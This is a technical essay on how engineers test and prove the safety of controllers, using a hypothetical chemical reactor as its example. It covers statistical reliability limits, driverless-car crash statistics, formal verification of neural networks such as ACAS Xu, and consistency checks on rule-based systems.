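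Confidence in the claim is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, so the controller must run without failure for three times the claimed average time between failures. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10 years therefore takes 30 years. Demonstrating the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years.

Many good controllers would fail a test that requires 30 years without a failure. A controller that fails once in 12 years on average is good enough, but has only an 8% chance of passing. Even one that fails once in 100 years on average has a 26% chance of failing the test. A test that allows one failure has to last about 47 years.

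Thirty identical reactors could complete the 30 years of testing in one year, but they would all run through the same summer. If a heatwave warms the river once in 10 years, a test in a cool year would miss it at all 30 sites.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which seems an odd thing for software to have. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain where the rate comes from. As in Pai's formula, all the randomness lies in the inputs. If each input has a small probability p of being one that the program gets wrong, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

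1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt),

so λ is Kp. If p varies with time, testers have to measure it separately for each time of interest, which takes longer still. For the reactor's network, p is close to zero in January and may be high in August.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one and make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except another long run without failure. This is a bigger problem for a neural network than for ordinary code, because retraining it on warm-water data changes weights that also determine its commands in cold water. A controller that learns online changes during the test.

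Finally, the test conditions must represent those in service. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

### Why accuracy on recorded data is not a failure rate

Developers of neural networks can already test a network in minutes by holding back some of their recorded data from training and measuring how often the network is right on that data. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, equate a network's error rate with its probability of failure on demand if the inputs are weighted by how often they occur, as in Pai's formula. That works for Pai's sign detector but not for a controller, because a controller's commands affect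 its next inputs.

Suppose the designers had trained the reactor's network to copy an experienced operator, and it chose the right valve position for 99.99% of the held-out readings. A batch has 3,600 readings, so if the errors are independent, about 30% of batches contain at least one. An error on the recorded data does not affect the next temperature, which followed from the operator's command, but in the plant the next temperature follows from the network's own wrong command. If the operator never allowed that temperature, the network has no example to copy and is likely to err again. In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first error, and the average batch contains about 580 wrong commands instead of the 0.36 expected from the held-out accuracy.

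Held-out accuracy can also make a controller look less safe than it is. A valve that is out of position for one second barely affects the vessel's temperature, and the next command usually corrects the position. Accuracy therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of dangerous failures.

It is better to test whole batches, with the network in control from start to finish. A batch counts as a failure if the controller causes a dangerous rise in temperature. If the reactor runs around the clock, one dangerous failure in 10 years is about one in 88,000 batches, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about 263,000 batches without a failure.

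### The limits found in 1993

Butler and Finelli at NASA considered flight software with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. Such software would fail once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

They then asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed and 0.0008 after the sixth. Flight software that handles 10 inputs a second needs a probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held that far.

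Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause failures most often are found first. Later bugs take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. In tests of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

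They also ask what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. After one failure-free year at the reactor, the chance that the next 10 years will also be free of failures is only 1 in 11. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can verify the target of 10⁻⁹ by testing alone. They do not conclude that the target is absurd. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

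According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, although it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. For a function in continuous use, demonstrating SIL 4 by testing would require at least 3 × 10⁸ hours without failure.

These results do not rule out less ambitious claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to even their target takes only 1.3 years. They thought this exception was of little use for real-time control, where inputs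 arrive many times a second. But the reactor's batches last an hour and its target is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a simulator can run a batch in one second, it can run 263,000 batches in three days.

### The same calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours. Their benchmarks are the rates for American drivers in 2013:

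| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

All the figures are for 95% confidence, and the last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before selling the cars, at least for deaths and injuries.

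### Starting from earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference shortens a test by using what the engineers already knew before it began. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

Suppose the engineers are 80% sure that the reactor's network fails no more than once in 100 years. Write θ for this belief, ε for the rate of 0.01 a year, and λ for the 0.1 a year that they want to claim. In the least favourable case, a good network fails at exactly the rate ε and a bad one fails only slightly more often than λ, because a test then has the most trouble telling them apart. After t years without failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

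θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)].

This method reaches 95% after 17 years instead of 30. With a prior belief of 90% it takes 8 years, but with 50% it takes 33, so in that case it saves no time.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify θ. They might base it on a record of success with the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no other evidence should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Reaching 90% would take eight earlier controllers, each with a failure rate of no more than once in 100 years. But confirming that rate for a single controller at 95% confidence takes 300 years of operation without failure.

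Assessors sometimes assign a probability that a simple conventional program has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for neural networks, because failures in them are too easy to find.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run years of operation in days, but it wastes most of that time on batches that don't fail. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers need to see about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate to within 20%. If one batch in 88,000 fails, they would need to simulate about 8.4 million batches.

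Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If a condition x has probability P(x) in real operation and Q(x) in the simulation, the estimated failure probability from n batches is

(1/n) Σ 1(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where 1(xᵢ) is 1 if batch i failed and 0 if not. Suppose the network fails whenever the water is at 28 °C or more, which happens in one batch in 88,000, and the testers make half of the simulated batches that warm. About 500 of 1,000 batches fail. Each counts as 1/44,000 of a failure, so the estimate is one in 88,000, accurate to about 6%.

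The estimate depends on P being accurate. If warm water occurs ten times as often as recorded, the estimate is ten times too low. The testers must also know roughly which conditions could cause failures. If they never simulate deposits on the temperature sensor, the estimate omits failures from that cause.

Adaptive stress testing looks for dangers that nobody has thought of. A second program, usually a reinforcement learner or a tree search, controls the disturbances. At each step it picks, for example, a change in water temperature or an error in the sensor reading. It earns a reward if the vessel overheats and loses reward for improbable disturbances. Over many batches it learns the most likely ways to make the controller fail. Engineers can then work on fixing those failures, but the method does not estimate the failure rate, and it may find no failures simply because the search was poor.

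*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that estimates crash rates. Its developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. They measured 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about surrounding vehicles and traffic lights, so the figure excludes crashes caused by camera errors. A rate of one crash in 240 miles is also easy to measure, so the experiment shows that a simulator can expose a bad planner but provides little evidence about whether it could confirm that a good one is reliable.

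All these methods measure how often the controller fails in the simulator. Bensalem and colleagues stress that developers must argue separately that simulated data match real data, and that an image can be photo-realistic without being real. The reactor's designers could have simulated 263,000 batches without a failure with water at 15 °C, and the controller would still have failed in August, when the water was warmer. If they think there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller miss its target, no number of simulated batches can make them more than 90% confident that it will meet the target. They can check the simulator against ordinary batches from the plant, but they have the fewest records of the rare conditions that matter most.

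### Counting scenarios instead of hours

Another reply is that hours are the wrong measure, because a thousand similar batches add little to the first. Testers can instead list the conditions that matter and check that the tests cover them. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible, so *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) counts pairs of conditions. Its example has three kinds of weather, three road surfaces, and straight or curved roads, which makes 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. One image of a sunny, straight, stone road and another of a rainy, curved, tarmac road together cover six pairs, or 29%.

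The reactor might have three ranges of water temperature, three feed concentrations, and a clean or fouled sensor, which again makes 21 pairs. Nine well-chosen batches can cover every pair, but they would still miss half of the 18 full combinations, perhaps including the one with warm water, concentrated feed and a fouled sensor. Nine batches are also too few to show that the controller fails only once in 10 years. Coverage is useful for showing which conditions have not been tested, but it does not measure how often those conditions occur, so it cannot give a failure rate. It also depends on the testers having listed the relevant factors, such as water temperature.

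Some testers instead measure how many of the network's neurons a set of tests activates. Bensalem and colleagues report that such measures correlate only weakly with actual defects.

### What driverless taxis have shown

Driverless taxis have since covered the distances that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, reports 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. A fleet with a true average of 9 over that distance would have 3 or fewer only 2% of the time, so luck does not explain the difference between 3 and 58.

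These are the company's own figures. Waymo's researchers published an earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it covered eleven types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

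The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These figures cover crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, and deciding which ones qualify takes judgement. Companies must report even trivial bumps, and ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* says the researchers counted only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. If the same share applies to Waymo, counting all its reported crashes would raise its rate to about 5.8, above the human figure, but that comparison would be unfair because people seldom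 report such bumps. Identifying crashes with injuries takes less judgement, and Waymo's rate for those was 81% lower.

Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, many of whom have old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

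The objection about roads is harder to answer. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Even among cities, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. This variation illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point that reliability is specific to an environment, and it makes the average a poor guide to the next city. Other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

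The 271 million miles nearly equal the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Proving a death rate 20% below the human one would take billions of miles. Waymo also collected the evidence largely by carrying passengers, over years in which its software kept changing. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours to drive. Even with no failures, that would support only a claimed failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times too high for an airliner.

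## Can a neural-network controller be proved safe?

Tests only sample the conditions that a controller will meet, and showing by testing that failures are very rare takes impractically long. A mathematical proof can cover every condition in a stated range. A trained network is a fixed formula, though a very long one, so proofs about its behaviour are possible in principle.

A safety proof can establish either of two claims. The weaker claim is that the network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in some set. For example, the valve is at least half open whenever the reactor is between 140 and 150 °C. The stronger claim is that when the network and plant run together in a closed loop, the temperature never reaches 150 °C from any permitted starting state. The reactor's owner needs the stronger claim, but many proofs of it use bounds on the network's output as a step.

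### Bounds on the output

Engineers can enforce some bounds without proving anything about the network, by adding a block after the controller that keeps every command within fixed limits. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared 31 conventional controllers with 31 that use AI, all built in the design tool Simulink. Blocks that enforce limits were largely missing from the AI controllers, although practitioners expected to find them. Such a block can prevent a command to open the valve to 130%, but it cannot guarantee that the valve is open wide enough for the current temperature.

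Verifiers work best on networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose that the reactor's network had only two of them:

h₁ = max(0, T − 140)

h₂ = max(0, T − 144)

y = 50 + 5h₁ − 4h₂,

where T is the temperature in °C and y is the valve opening in per cent. To prove that y is at least 50 whenever T is between 140 and 150, a verifier searches for a counterexample, a temperature in that range for which y is below 50. If it can show that none exists, the claim is true.

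The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programming, a standard method, solves those quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

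Bounds remove many of the combinations. In the example, T − 140 is never negative, so h₁ is always active. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 10 and h₂ between 0 and 6, y must lie between 50 − 24 = 26 and 50 + 50 = 100. The lower bound of 26 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which would require the reactor to be at 140 °C and 150 °C at once.

The verifier can now split the problem into two cases, depending on whether h₂ is active. Up to 144 °C, h₂ is inactive and y = 50 + 5(T − 140), which rises from 50 to 70. Above 144 °C, h₂ is active and y = 66 + (T − 140), which rises from 70 to 76. The valve is at least half open in both cases, so the proof is complete.

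A tighter bound makes the split unnecessary. Between 140 and 150 °C, h₂ never exceeds 0.6(T − 140), the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

y ≥ 50 + 5(T − 140) − 4 × 0.6(T − 140) = 50 + 2.6(T − 140) ≥ 50.

This bound is better because it treats both neurons as functions of the same temperature. Many current verifiers carry such lines through the network layer by layer and split a ReLU only if the final bound is still too loose.

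### Following the loop step by step

A half-open valve may still not cool the reactor enough. To find out, engineers need a model of the plant. Suppose that the reaction would heat the vessel by 3 °C a minute without cooling, and that each percentage point of valve opening removes 0.05 °C a minute. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the network acts once a minute. The temperature a minute later is then

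T + 3 − 0.05y.

Reachability analysis starts with the set of all permitted starting states, here temperatures from 140 to 144 °C. It computes a set that contains every temperature possible a minute later, then repeats the step from each new set. If none of the sets includes 150 °C, the reactor is safe for the period analysed.

In this example, when the temperature is between 140 and 144 °C, its distance from 142 °C shrinks by a quarter every minute, so it never leaves that range. But an analysis that computes the range of valve openings first and the range of temperatures afterwards misses this. With the valve between 50% and 70% open, it puts the next temperature between 140 + 3 − 3.5 = 139.5 °C and 144 + 3 − 2.5 = 144.5 °C. The upper figure combines the highest temperature with the valve opening for the lowest. Each step starts from the enlarged range left by the last, so the upper limit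 rises by 0.5 °C every minute. After 12 minutes it reaches 150 °C, and the analysis fails to prove that the reactor is safe.

When a plant has several variables, a box drawn around a slanted or curved region of states also contains states that the plant cannot reach, which adds further errors. Clavière and colleagues studied a controller that chooses among five commands, so each set of states could lead to as many as five new ones. To stop the number of sets from growing exponentially, they merged the closest ones into larger boxes, which made the analysis faster but less precise.

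One remedy is to divide the starting set. If the analysis splits the reactor's starting range into four 1 °C pieces, the temperatures a minute later lie between 140.25 and 143.75 °C. That is inside the original range, so the same argument applies to every later minute and the reactor stays safe. The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of variables, however, since four pieces for each of five variables make 1,024 boxes.

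### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A single function, called a Lyapunov function, can replace the sequence of sets. It assigns each state a number V, much like an energy. If V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing until the plant reaches the target, then the plant settles there. For the reactor, V = (T − 142)² works between 140 and 144 °C because it falls to 9/16 of its value every minute. Control engineers also use Lyapunov functions for other kinds of controller, including fuzzy ones.

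A plant that settles in the end may still pass through a dangerous state on the way. A barrier certificate addresses that problem directly. As Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, define it, it is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state;
- B is positive in every unsafe state;
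- wherever B is zero, it is decreasing.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the plant would have to pass through a point where B is zero and increasing, which the last condition rules out. For the reactor, B = T − 146 works. It lies between −6 and −2 at the start and is at least 4 in any unsafe state. At 146 °C the network opens the valve to 72%, so the temperature changes by 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 °C a minute. If the network responds continuously, the temperature cannot rise past 146 °C, however long the batch lasts. By contrast, reachability analysis usually covers only a finite period, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

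With one variable, a certificate is easy to guess. For larger plants, a program has to search for one. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, describe a loop in which one program proposes and another checks:

1. Simulate the plant from random starting states.
2. Fit a function that is positive and decreases along all the simulated runs.
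3. Ask a solver whether there is any state, simulated or not, in which the function fails to decrease.
4. If the solver finds one, simulate a run from that state, add it to the data and fit the function again.
5. If the solver shows that there is none, look for a level of the function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and have the solver check that too.

They used this loop to prove that a simulated car stays near its path, with steering networks of up to a thousand neurons. Errors in the fitting step don't invalidate the proof, because it rests only on the solver's checks. If the loop stops without finding a certificate, the controller may be safe or unsafe.

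Zhao and colleagues train the controller and its certificate together. They sample points from the space of states, penalise both networks wherever a condition fails, and pass the result to a solver. For a similar car, a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a certificate with 10 were enough. They found that controllers trained this way usually kept to the safety limits but could otherwise perform poorly, for example by being unstable. (Barrier functions can also correct commands during operation, which is a separate use.)

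Verification was difficult even for a simple spacecraft. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) trained a network to dock one craft with another in two dimensions, under a speed limit that tightens as they approach. To make a proof feasible, they cut the two hidden layers from 256 to 20 neurons each and the starting distance from 150 m to 5 m. They could then prove that the craft eventually docks, and a certificate-based method produced a controller that provably behaves safely. Several reachability methods failed on the same problem. Simplifying both the controller and its task to suit the verifier is reasonable only if the smaller controller is still good enough to use.

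### ACAS Xu

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design stored its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that they would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

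Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to prove claims about an early prototype of these networks. It extends linear programming by allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent during the search, and it splits a ReLU only after several attempts to repair it. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Given up to four hours for each of eight simple test problems, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

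In 2017, Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For a distant and much slower intruder, it proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set bound in 41 networks, but it ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also found counterexamples in 35 networks to a claim that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in a similar situation. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the claim, which shows how hard it is to specify the behaviour of even a five-input network.

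None of these results proves that the aircraft will not collide, since a network can advise a turn too late. Clavière and colleagues analysed the closed loop with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes, and split a box further whenever the proof failed. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The remaining 9.7% may be dangerous, or the computed sets may be too large to prove them safe. The researchers suggest switching to a more robust controller in those states.

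Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that some starting states are dangerous. They started from every state in which the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards to the states that could have led there. They rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid, which left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one instead of analysing their internals. This usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

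The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A real aircraft would not have these advantages, so the collisions are strong evidence against the prototype. When the intruder could fly at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner (1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h). At 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found a collision with the original networks. They also proved the rounded system safe for one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs check for collisions only once a second. In the faster case, two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less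 than half a second, so a collision could occur between checks.

Random simulation, by comparison, found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude. For encounters in which the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in every 14 batches of that size. A test team could easily have run such a batch and seen no collisions.

### Size and speed in 2026

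Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute claims about networks alone. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller ones where necessary. The time limits for the questions in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each.

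The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because much depends on the range of inputs. A typical question about an image classifier is whether its answer for a single picture stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Many ReLUs cannot change state over such a small range, which makes the question easier. The ACAS Xu questions cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so they can be hard even for a network of 300 ReLUs.

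Proofs about closed loops still cover much smaller problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison in which four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's distance from the car in front, which suddenly brakes. The tools must determine whether the gap stays safe for 5 seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so the analysis must cover 50 steps. Another benchmark uses a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and also runs for 50 steps, but the vehicle's starting position may vary by only 0.05 units in each direction.

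The reactor's network acts 3,600 times in a batch and has a hundred thousand weights. Its single input and slow plant would make verification easier, and a certificate would remove the need to follow every step. But the benchmarks give little reason to expect that a tool could verify the network as trained. The designers would probably have to train a smaller one, as Mandal and colleagues did.

### What the proof assumes

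A proof about the closed loop holds for the plant model, which may differ from the plant. In the model for the reactor example, each percentage point of valve opening removes 0.05 °C a minute. Suppose warm August water and scale in the cooling jacket reduce this to 0.038 °C. At 146 °C, with the valve 72% open, the temperature then rises by 3 − 0.038 × 72 = 0.26 °C a minute. The barrier certificate, though still correct for the model, is invalid for the actual reactor, which goes on to pass 150 °C.

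Engineers usually respond by proving the claim for a range of plants. At 146 °C the certificate is valid as long as each percentage point of valve opening removes more than 3/72, or about 0.042 °C a minute, so it tolerates losing less than one sixth of the cooling. To cover the August conditions as well, the network would have to open the valve to at least 79% at that temperature. The reactor would then run cooler and make less product for the rest of the year. Engineers also have to choose the range of plants before the proof begins, and the proof cannot show whether they left something out.

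Delay causes a similar problem. With the rise of 1 °C a second and the five-second delay of the earlier example, a reactor at 146 °C would reach 151 °C before a new valve position had any effect. A proof can account for the delay by including the last five commands in the state, but this turns a one-variable problem into a six-variable one. Verifiers sometimes simplify the timing. According to Sasaki and colleagues, one of their four tools, immrax, can only treat the controller as responding continuously, so it analyses a slightly different system from one that acts every 0.1 seconds.

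The arithmetic can also differ, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and repaired accumulated errors, but they say this does not guarantee a correct proof. Until 2026, VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so the judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a claim and another tool's counterexample to it. The organisers now require the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. If its output is wrong by no more than 0.0001, they award the points but do not count it as disproving another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

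Rounding hardly matters for a valve. If the two-neuron network opens the valve to 49.9999% instead of 50%, the reactor will not be noticeably hotter, and the designers can allow for the error by proving a slightly stronger claim. ACAS Xu is more sensitive to rounding because it follows the advice with the best score. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error could change the advice from a left turn to a right turn. No margin removes such ties completely, so a proof has to show that either choice is safe wherever the scores are close.

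Another reply is to verify the system in the form in which it will run. If engineers build Bak and Tran's input rounding into the aircraft, the networks can receive only inputs from the grid, which the proof covers. The proof does not cover the networks without the rounding. Engineers also often round a network's weights to whole numbers to save memory. This changes the network's commands, so a proof about the original network no longer applies. They can verify the rounded network instead, and because whole-number arithmetic can be exact, it can give the same result on every processor. Tuncali and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume that the deployed controller would use exactly the weights and functions they gave the solver.

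Controllers that use camera images are the hardest to prove safe, because nobody can specify which of all possible arrays of pixels show a clear road. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state which encounters a proof must cover. For images, verifiers can show that small changes to particular pictures do not change the network's answer, but this does not cover a shadow across the road, which changes many pixels by a large amount. Engineers can instead prove that the car stays in its lane as long as the camera system locates the lane to within, say, 20 cm. This proof covers the steering, but the car's safety still depends on how often the camera system's error is larger, which engineers can only measure by testing.

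## How are rule-based, fuzzy and planning controllers checked?

A neural network is hard to verify partly because nobody can say what each of its weights is for. In an expert system, a fuzzy controller or a planner, people write the knowledge in a form that others can read, so programs can check it for several kinds of mistake before the controller runs. Most of these checks compare parts of the written knowledge with each other rather than with the plant, so the plant may still behave differently from what the knowledge describes.

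### Anomalies in a rule base

Suppose that a rule-based supervisor chooses the reactor's target temperature. The water can be cold, mild or warm, and the feed can be normal or concentrated. The supervisor has seven rules:

1. If the water is cold, set the target to 142 °C.
2. If the water is cold and the feed is normal, set the target to 142 °C.
3. If the feed is concentrated, set the target to 135 °C.
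4. If the water is warm, the cooling is weak.
5. If the cooling is weak, set the target to 135 °C.
6. If the water is warm, set the target to 135 °C.
7. If the cooling is weak, the water is warm.

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define the anomalies that checking programs look for. This small rule base has all of them:

- Conflict: a permitted input leads to conclusions that cannot both hold. With cold water and concentrated feed, rule 1 sets 142 °C and rule 3 sets 135 °C.
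- Redundancy: removing a rule never changes the final conclusion. Rules 4 and 5 already lead from warm water to 135 °C, so rule 6 adds nothing.
- Subsumption: a rule repeats the conclusion of a more general one and only adds conditions, as rule 2 does to rule 1.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its start, as rules 4 and 7 do.
- Missing case: a permitted input leads to no final conclusion. Mild water with normal feed gives no target at all.

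An anomaly is not always an error. The loop between rules 4 and 7 is harmless as long as a thermometer supplies the water temperature from outside. Rule 6 may be a deliberate shortcut, but an engineer who later lowers the target in rule 5 and forgets rule 6 will create a conflict. The existing conflict is more serious because the target depends on which rule the inference engine gives priority. If it gives priority to rule 1, a concentrated feed runs at the higher temperature even though it gives off more heat.

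A checker can find a conflict only if it can identify which conclusions are incompatible. Two different targets are obviously incompatible, but "open the coolant valve fully" and "stop the coolant pump" do not logically contradict each other, so an expert has to declare that they must never occur together.

### Why the number of cases explodes

The supervisor has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of inputs, so a program can try them all. Ten inputs with three values each would have 59,049 combinations. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh describe a rule base with 144 rules and 49 inputs of three values each, which has 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than seven million years.

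Comparing the rules in pairs takes much less computation, since 144 rules make only 10,296 pairs. It would find that rule 1 subsumes rule 2, but it would miss the redundancy of rule 6, which appears only when a program follows the chain through rules 4 and 5. Following chains takes longer. KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T Bell Laboratories, needed 10 hours of computing to check a base of 570 rules in the 1980s.

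Preece and colleagues used their own tool, COVER, to find missing cases in the 144 rules, and it generated only about 11,000 combinations. COVER checks inputs together only if the existing rules already connect them, and it starts with the smallest combinations. If a combination of two inputs has no conclusion, COVER need not check larger combinations that contain it. Preece acknowledges in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the tool may not detect that a rule connecting two inputs is missing if the rules' author never connected them. None of the supervisor's rules mentions deposits on the temperature sensor, so COVER would not check whether the rules give a target for when the sensor reads low.

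According to Preece, Boeing analysed seven of its own systems with a later version of KB-Reducer and found a variety of faults, and COVER found others in systems from NASA, Bell Canada, 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks, such as those for a rule whose condition no input can satisfy, found the largest share. That is encouraging for anyone with a large rule base and little computing time, but it also suggests that many of the faults were clerical errors.

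### Consistent rules can still be wrong

The designers can repair the supervisor by restricting rule 1 to normal feed, deleting rules 2, 6 and 7, and adding a target of 140 °C for mild water with normal feed. All six combinations then lead to exactly one target, and the rule base passes every check.

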